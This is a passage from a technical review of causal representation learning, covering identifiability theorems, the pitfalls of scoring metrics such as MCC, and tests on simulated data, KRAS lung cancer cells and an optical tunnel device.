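Ahuja and colleagues note that their theorem for do-interventions also covers data obtained by selection, such as all images with a certain background colour. In the linear example with V2 = −V1 + U2, the biologist could select the cells with V2 = 2 instead of setting V2 to 2. Under polynomial mixing, she would find V2 as before, by looking for a learned variable that is constant in the selected cells.

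Among the selected cells, V1 has mean −1 and variance 1/2, whereas in a real experiment it would keep its mean of 0 and variance of 1. A researcher who mistook the selection for an experiment would recover the right variables but wrongly conclude that programme 2 influences programme 1.

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* argues that many methods in the field identify variables by finding what stays the same across groups of data, and that the reason it stays the same need not be causal. Most of the results above fit this description. After a do-intervention, all the cells share one value of the target variable, and a pair shares the values of all variables that the intervention does not affect. An experiment on V2 leaves the distribution of V1 unchanged. The perfect intervention excludes V2 + g(V1) only because it makes V1 and V2 independent, and data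 from a population in which they happened to be independent could exclude it too.

The argument is convincing for recovering the variables, but the selection example shows that it does not extend to the causal arrows between them. To draw an arrow, the biologist has to know which mechanism an experiment changed or make assumptions about the mechanisms, as Ng and colleagues do. She also needs causal knowledge to judge whether an invariance is plausible.

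The table compares this section's results, which determine the variables at best up to relabelling and rescaling. "Original" means a dataset without interventions.

| Result | Data | Latent model | Mixing | Variables recovered | Graph recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchholz and colleagues | Original, one perfect intervention per variable | Linear, normal noise | Any smooth invertible | All | Full |
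| Buchholz and colleagues | Original, one soft intervention per variable that changes the dependence on its causes | Linear, normal noise | Any smooth invertible | Up to linear mixtures | Ancestors |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Original, one do-intervention per variable | Almost any | Polynomial | All | By structure learning on the recovered variables |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Original only | Limited ranges, all combinations occur | Polynomial | All | As far as observational data allow |
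| Zhang, Squires and colleagues | Original, one soft intervention per variable | Effects that no linear combination can hide | Polynomial | Up to mixing with ancestors | Ancestors, or full under a further condition |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Several soft interventions per variable, grouped by target | Any | Any smooth invertible | Up to surrounding parents | Full |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | As many varied environments as variables | Linear, non-normal noise | Linear | Up to surrounding parents | Full |
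| Zhang, Xie and colleagues | Many varied environments (six for V1 → V2) | Any | Any smooth invertible | Up to intimate neighbours | Undirected |
| Ng and colleagues | Many varied environments (eight for V1 → V2) | Nonlinear, normal noise | Any smooth invertible | Up to surrounding parents | Full |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Pairs before and after unknown perfect interventions | Each variable an invertible function of its noise | Any smooth invertible | All | Full |

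## Do trained models recover the true variables in practice?

The theorems describe what unlimited data would determine. In practice, a biologist's learned variables could be wrong because even unlimited data would not determine the true ones, because she has too few cells, or because her algorithm did not find the best-fitting model.

- The data do not identify the answer, because a spurious representation fits them as well as the true one.
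- An assumption is false. For example, the mixing may be noisy, or one experiment may change two programmes.
- The estimate is poor. The data would be sufficient in principle, but there are too few cells or the training stops at a bad fit.

To find out which explanation applies, researchers test methods on data whose hidden variables they know, usually because they simulated the data. They then need a score for how well the learned variables match the true ones.

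### How to score a representation

The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Researchers compute the absolute correlation between every learned variable and every true one, pair the variables to maximize the total, and average over the pairs. A perfect match scores 1. Some use rank correlations instead, which depend only on the order of the values and so are unaffected by any rescaling that preserves that order.

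The running example with V1 ~ N(0,1) and V2 = V1 + U2 shows how the score can mislead.

| Learned variables | Correct up to rescaling? | MCC | MCC with rank correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 and −3V2 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| V1 + V1³ and V2 + V2³ | Yes | 0.84 | 1 |
| V1 and U2 (independent solution) | No | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| V1 and V1 + V2 | No | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The independent solution scores slightly higher than a correct representation with nonlinear scales. Using rank correlations corrects the score in the second row but not those in the last two. V1 and V2 are correlated, so a mixture of the two resembles both.

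Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) studied such errors systematically in *Who Guards the Guardians?*. They built encoders by formula instead of training them, so any wrong score had to come from the metric. They compared MCC with two other common scores, R² and DCI-D. R² is the share of a true variable's variance that a predictor can explain from the learned variables. DCI-D measures whether each learned variable helps predict only one true variable.

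When the true variables were correlated, MCC reached 0.97 for encoders that mixed them, and DCI-D was too low for encoders that separated them. DCI-D was also perfect for an encoder that had lost nine of ten variables. When the encoder had more outputs than there were true variables, MCC was again too high for encoders that mixed the variables.

An encoder that outputs random numbers should score zero, but its MCC is roughly √(2 log m / n), where m is the number of learned variables and n is the number of samples. With 1,000 learned variables and 100 sampled cells, its MCC is about 0.37.

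R² was the metric most robust to correlated variables, extra outputs and random encoders, but it also doesn't detect lost variables. It can't detect linear mixing either. In the last row of the table, V2 equals the second learned variable minus the first, so a linear predictor reaches an R² of 1.

### Two hidden variables and four candidate models

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested their two-variable theorem on 50 simulated systems. In each, V1 is standard normal and V2 = αV1 + U2, where α is a random number between 2 and 10 or between −10 and −2. A small neural network with random weights mixes the two variables into two observations. Each system has three datasets of 200,000 samples, one without interventions and one for a perfect intervention on each variable, which gives that variable a mean of 2 or −2.

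They fitted four models to each system, one for each combination of arrow or no arrow and correct or swapped intervention targets. Each model was a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one. Invertibility allows exact computation of the likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the data. They trained each model from three random starting points and kept the version with the highest likelihood on validation data held out from training.

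Only the model with the right graph and the right targets recovered the variables, with an MCC close to 1. That score alone would be weak evidence, because the correlation between V1 and V2 is at least 0.89 in these systems. With α = 2, the wrong pair V1 and V1 + V2 would score above 0.99. The comparison is stronger evidence, because the three misspecified models did not score close to 1 on the same correlated variables.

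The correct model also had the highest validation likelihood in the majority of the 50 systems. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that likelihood can be a reliable criterion for choosing the graph and the targets. But a majority can still leave many exceptions. A biologist has only one system, and if it is an exception, she will choose a wrong graph or wrong targets and therefore recover the wrong variables. She could not detect the error from the likelihoods alone. She could at least retrain the models from new starting points and distrust a narrow lead if the highest-scoring model changes between runs.

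These exceptions probably come from poor estimation. The hidden variables had linear relations and normal noise, and Buchholz and colleagues proved that in this case one perfect intervention per variable is enough to identify them. With unlimited data and perfect training, the correct model would therefore fit best every time. Each dataset had 200,000 samples, so imperfect training seems a likelier cause than too little data.

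The experiment did not test what happens when an assumption fails, because all four models had the right number of hidden variables and the right type of mechanism. Likelihood can only rank the models that a researcher includes.

### The cost of trying every candidate

Fitting a separate model for each graph and each assignment of intervention targets quickly becomes infeasible as the number of variables grows. If we fix the causal order of the learned variables, as von Kügelgen and colleagues do, each pair of variables either has an arrow or doesn't, so the number of graphs doubles with every additional pair.

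| Hidden variables | Graphs | Target assignments | Combinations | Without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 48 | 25 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 29,281 |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 3,628,800 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |

The last column excludes combinations that only relabel another, but their number still grows almost as fast. Training each model from three starting points triples the number of training runs.

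In a second experiment, von Kügelgen and colleagues avoided the search over graphs. They simulated 20 systems in which V1 causes both V2 and V3 through nonlinear mechanisms. They represented the whole causal model with a second normalizing flow in which each variable could depend on any earlier one, so they had to compare only the six target assignments.

The correct assignment, or the equivalent one that swaps the two effects, had the highest likelihood in most systems. The other four gave much lower MCCs. Each variable had only one perfect intervention, so these results support the conjecture that one per variable is enough even with more than two variables. But the margins were smaller than with two variables, and the second flow may have learned false arrows or missed real ones. Even with this shortcut, ten variables would require 3.6 million assignments.

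Linear mixing requires far less computation. The algorithm of Squires and colleagues, which recovers variables from changes in the inverse covariance matrix, takes a number of steps proportional to K²p³ for K interventions and p genes. With 83 of each, K²p³ is about four billion, and an ordinary computer can do that many steps in seconds.

### A linear method on simulated data

Squires and colleagues ran their algorithm on 500 random models, each with five hidden and ten observed variables. Each pair of hidden variables had a 75 per cent chance of being connected by an arrow, and each hidden variable received one perfect intervention. As the sample size grew from 2,500 to 250,000, the median errors in the mixing weights and arrow strengths fell, and the algorithm identified all five intervention targets in a larger share of the models.

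The simulated data satisfied every assumption of the theorem, so the remaining errors come from estimation. More samples reduce these errors but may not remove them all, because the algorithm's 99 per cent threshold for rank 1 can make it miss an arrow at any sample size, as in the two-gene example. The median error can fall even if a minority of models still miss an arrow for this reason.

They also tested whether a researcher can detect when the assumption that each experiment targets a single variable is false. If the assumption holds, the change in the inverse covariance has rank at most 2. They simulated another 500 models in which every experiment targeted two variables, and checked how much of each change the two largest singular values explained. With only 2,500 samples, this check distinguished the two-target models from the single-target ones much better than guessing.

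But the check misses experiments with two targets when the hidden variables have no arrows between them, because these experiments also produce a change of rank 2 at most.

### Lung cancer cells

Squires and colleagues then used data from about 90,000 lung cancer cells. Each cell carried a version of KRAS, a gene that often drives cancer, and the dataset included 83 mutations that change the KRAS protein. Cells with the normal gene served as the original data.

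They first used the cells to build a realistic simulation. They chose ten mutations with large effects and 100 genes involved in cell growth, fitted their model, set small coefficients to zero and treated the result as the truth. They then simulated new data from it and recovered the model. The coefficients were smaller than in the first simulations, so they used between 1 million and 100 million samples. The smallest simulated dataset is 11 times as large as the real experiment, which could still have far too few cells for the method to work.

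The true hidden variables in the real cells are unknown. Squires and colleagues ran the algorithm on all 83 mutations and 83 genes and obtained a graph over 83 hidden variables. In this graph, five mutations at positions 12 and 13 of the protein act on variables with many effects. This is encouraging because mutations at these positions are known to drive cancer.

They also applied the encoder to tumour samples from 589 lung cancer patients in a separate database. Five of the 83 learned variables were associated with survival at a significance level of 0.1 after correction for multiple tests. Only one of the five, the target of the mutation G12R, was also among the highly connected variables.

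The association with survival is the closest the study comes to a test on held-out data, but it doesn't test whether the variables are causal. If two gene programmes affect survival, many mixtures of the two will also be associated with it. Squires and colleagues call the output exploratory and present the analysis as a hypothetical workflow.

The assumptions are also doubtful here. The algorithm sets the number of hidden variables equal to the number of experiments and gives each experiment its own target, so the graph has 83 variables because there are 83 mutations. But all the mutations alter the same protein, and two at the same position could well act on the same programme. There is also no reason to expect a mutation to act as a perfect intervention.

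A stricter test would be to predict the effect of a perturbation the model has never seen. Zhang, Squires and colleagues use their model to predict the effects of combined gene perturbations, and researchers can compare these predictions with held-out cells. Good predictions would help a biologist choose her next experiment, but the team's theorem implies that they would not show she has found the gene programmes.

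Simulation remains the only way to check recovered variables against the true ones. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* uses data simulated from a known protein-signalling network and finds that sharing information across experiments gives more accurate estimates of the hidden variables than the alternatives. The method requires a known graph, known intervention targets, and perpendicular columns of mixing weights, so its success doesn't show that a biologist could recover the variables without meeting these requirements.

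### A test on an optical device

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a real system whose true variables are known. The system is a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarisers in between. The true variables are the five settings that determine what the camera records: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. A computer chooses the settings, so the researchers can impose any causal relations among them.

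The test examines only the mixing function, because the causal model is artificial. A method that fails on such a simple device will probably fail on harder systems, but one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere.

Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images labelled with the true settings to check that the images contain enough information. On 500 new images, it predicted the settings with an R² of 0.976. They also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel. If a method succeeds on simulated images but fails on real ones, the difference between the two kinds of image is the likely cause of the failure.

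They tested three methods. The first, from Buchholz and colleagues, assumes linear relations and normally distributed noise among the hidden variables and allows any smooth invertible mixing. It received 10,000 images from the original system and 10,000 from an intervention on each of the five settings. It learns the arrow strengths during training instead of trying every graph.

| Images | MCC | Errors in the graph |
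|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.891 | 2.0 |
| Real | 0.285 | 7.6 |

The figures are averages over five training runs, and a reversed arrow counts as two errors. On real images, each run produced a very different graph. Gamella and colleagues trace the failure to noise. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds noise, so the same settings do not always give the same image. The method assumes that they do, which makes this the clearest case of a false assumption in these studies.

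The method did well on simulated images, but it was given the number of arrows in the true graph when it turned its arrow strengths into a graph, and a biologist would not know that number. The settings are also correlated, which can inflate MCC.

The interventions may matter too. Gamella and colleagues describe them as shifts in the target's mean. If the target still depended on its causes after these shifts, then by Buchholz and colleagues' result the data would not determine the graph, and no method could be expected to score perfectly. The interventions were the same for real and simulated images, so this would not explain the gap between the two.

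The second method compares several views of the same scene and tries to recover the settings that influence all of them. It received the camera images and readings from the lamp, two light sensors and a sensor on each polariser. It recovered the three colours from the images and the light readings. It should also have recovered a polariser's angle from the images and that polariser's sensor, which measures it almost perfectly, but the image encoder failed to capture the angle.

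The images contain enough information to predict the angles, since the same encoder did so with an R² of 0.993 when it was trained on the true values. The angles are hard to see, however, because the brightness at the centre of the image depends only on the difference between them, and the individual angles show up only in faint reflections at the edge. The method did no better on simulated images, so noise cannot be the main problem. Gamella and colleagues suspect a combination of false assumptions and poor optimisation, and the supervised result suggests that the problem is mostly in training.

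The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences in which the settings change over time. Gamella and colleagues trained it on 80,000 images in order, with labels showing which setting they had intervened on at each step. Ideally, R² would be near 1 between each setting and the learned variables assigned to it, and near 0 elsewhere. The average R² for the assigned variables was 0.09 on real images and 0.12 on simulated ones, while the highest R² for a wrong pairing was above 0.6 in both cases. Longer training and several changes to the model did not help.

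CITRIS fails equally on simulated images, so the noise in the tunnel can't be the main cause. The cause may be the training, the amount of data or the network's design, but Gamella and colleagues could not determine which. Before running the three methods, they had reproduced simulated experiments from the original papers, which makes a simple programming error less likely. Reproducing all their results takes about 100 hours on a powerful graphics processor, so the amount of computation was not the obstacle.

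In the conference version, Gamella and colleagues wrote that all three methods fail to recover the settings. After discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the method that compares views, and his colleagues, they changed this to say that the methods fail to recover the settings consistently. They also clarified that different settings produce different images, and corrected a statement about R². Because the settings are correlated, a method can predict a setting it was supposed to ignore, so a high R² for that setting doesn't prove that the method failed.

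*CIDER-FM* (2026) introduces a model and uses the tunnel to test how well it predicts a light sensor's reading after an intervention on the red light, with the polariser angles hidden. Predicting a measured quantity does not show whether the hidden angles can be recovered. *CausalVerse* (2025) offers about 200,000 simulated images and 3 million video frames with known causal variables. Its scenes are more varied than the tunnel's, but they lack the real camera noise that made Buchholz and colleagues' method fail.

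Finding the graph is hard in the tunnel even when the variables are measured. *CausalArena* (2026) reports that GIES, an algorithm that searches for the graph that best fits observational and interventional data together, found 72 per cent of the true arrows, but only 42 per cent of the arrows it drew were correct. Even a method that recovered the hidden variables perfectly would return many false arrows if it then used such an algorithm to find the graph.
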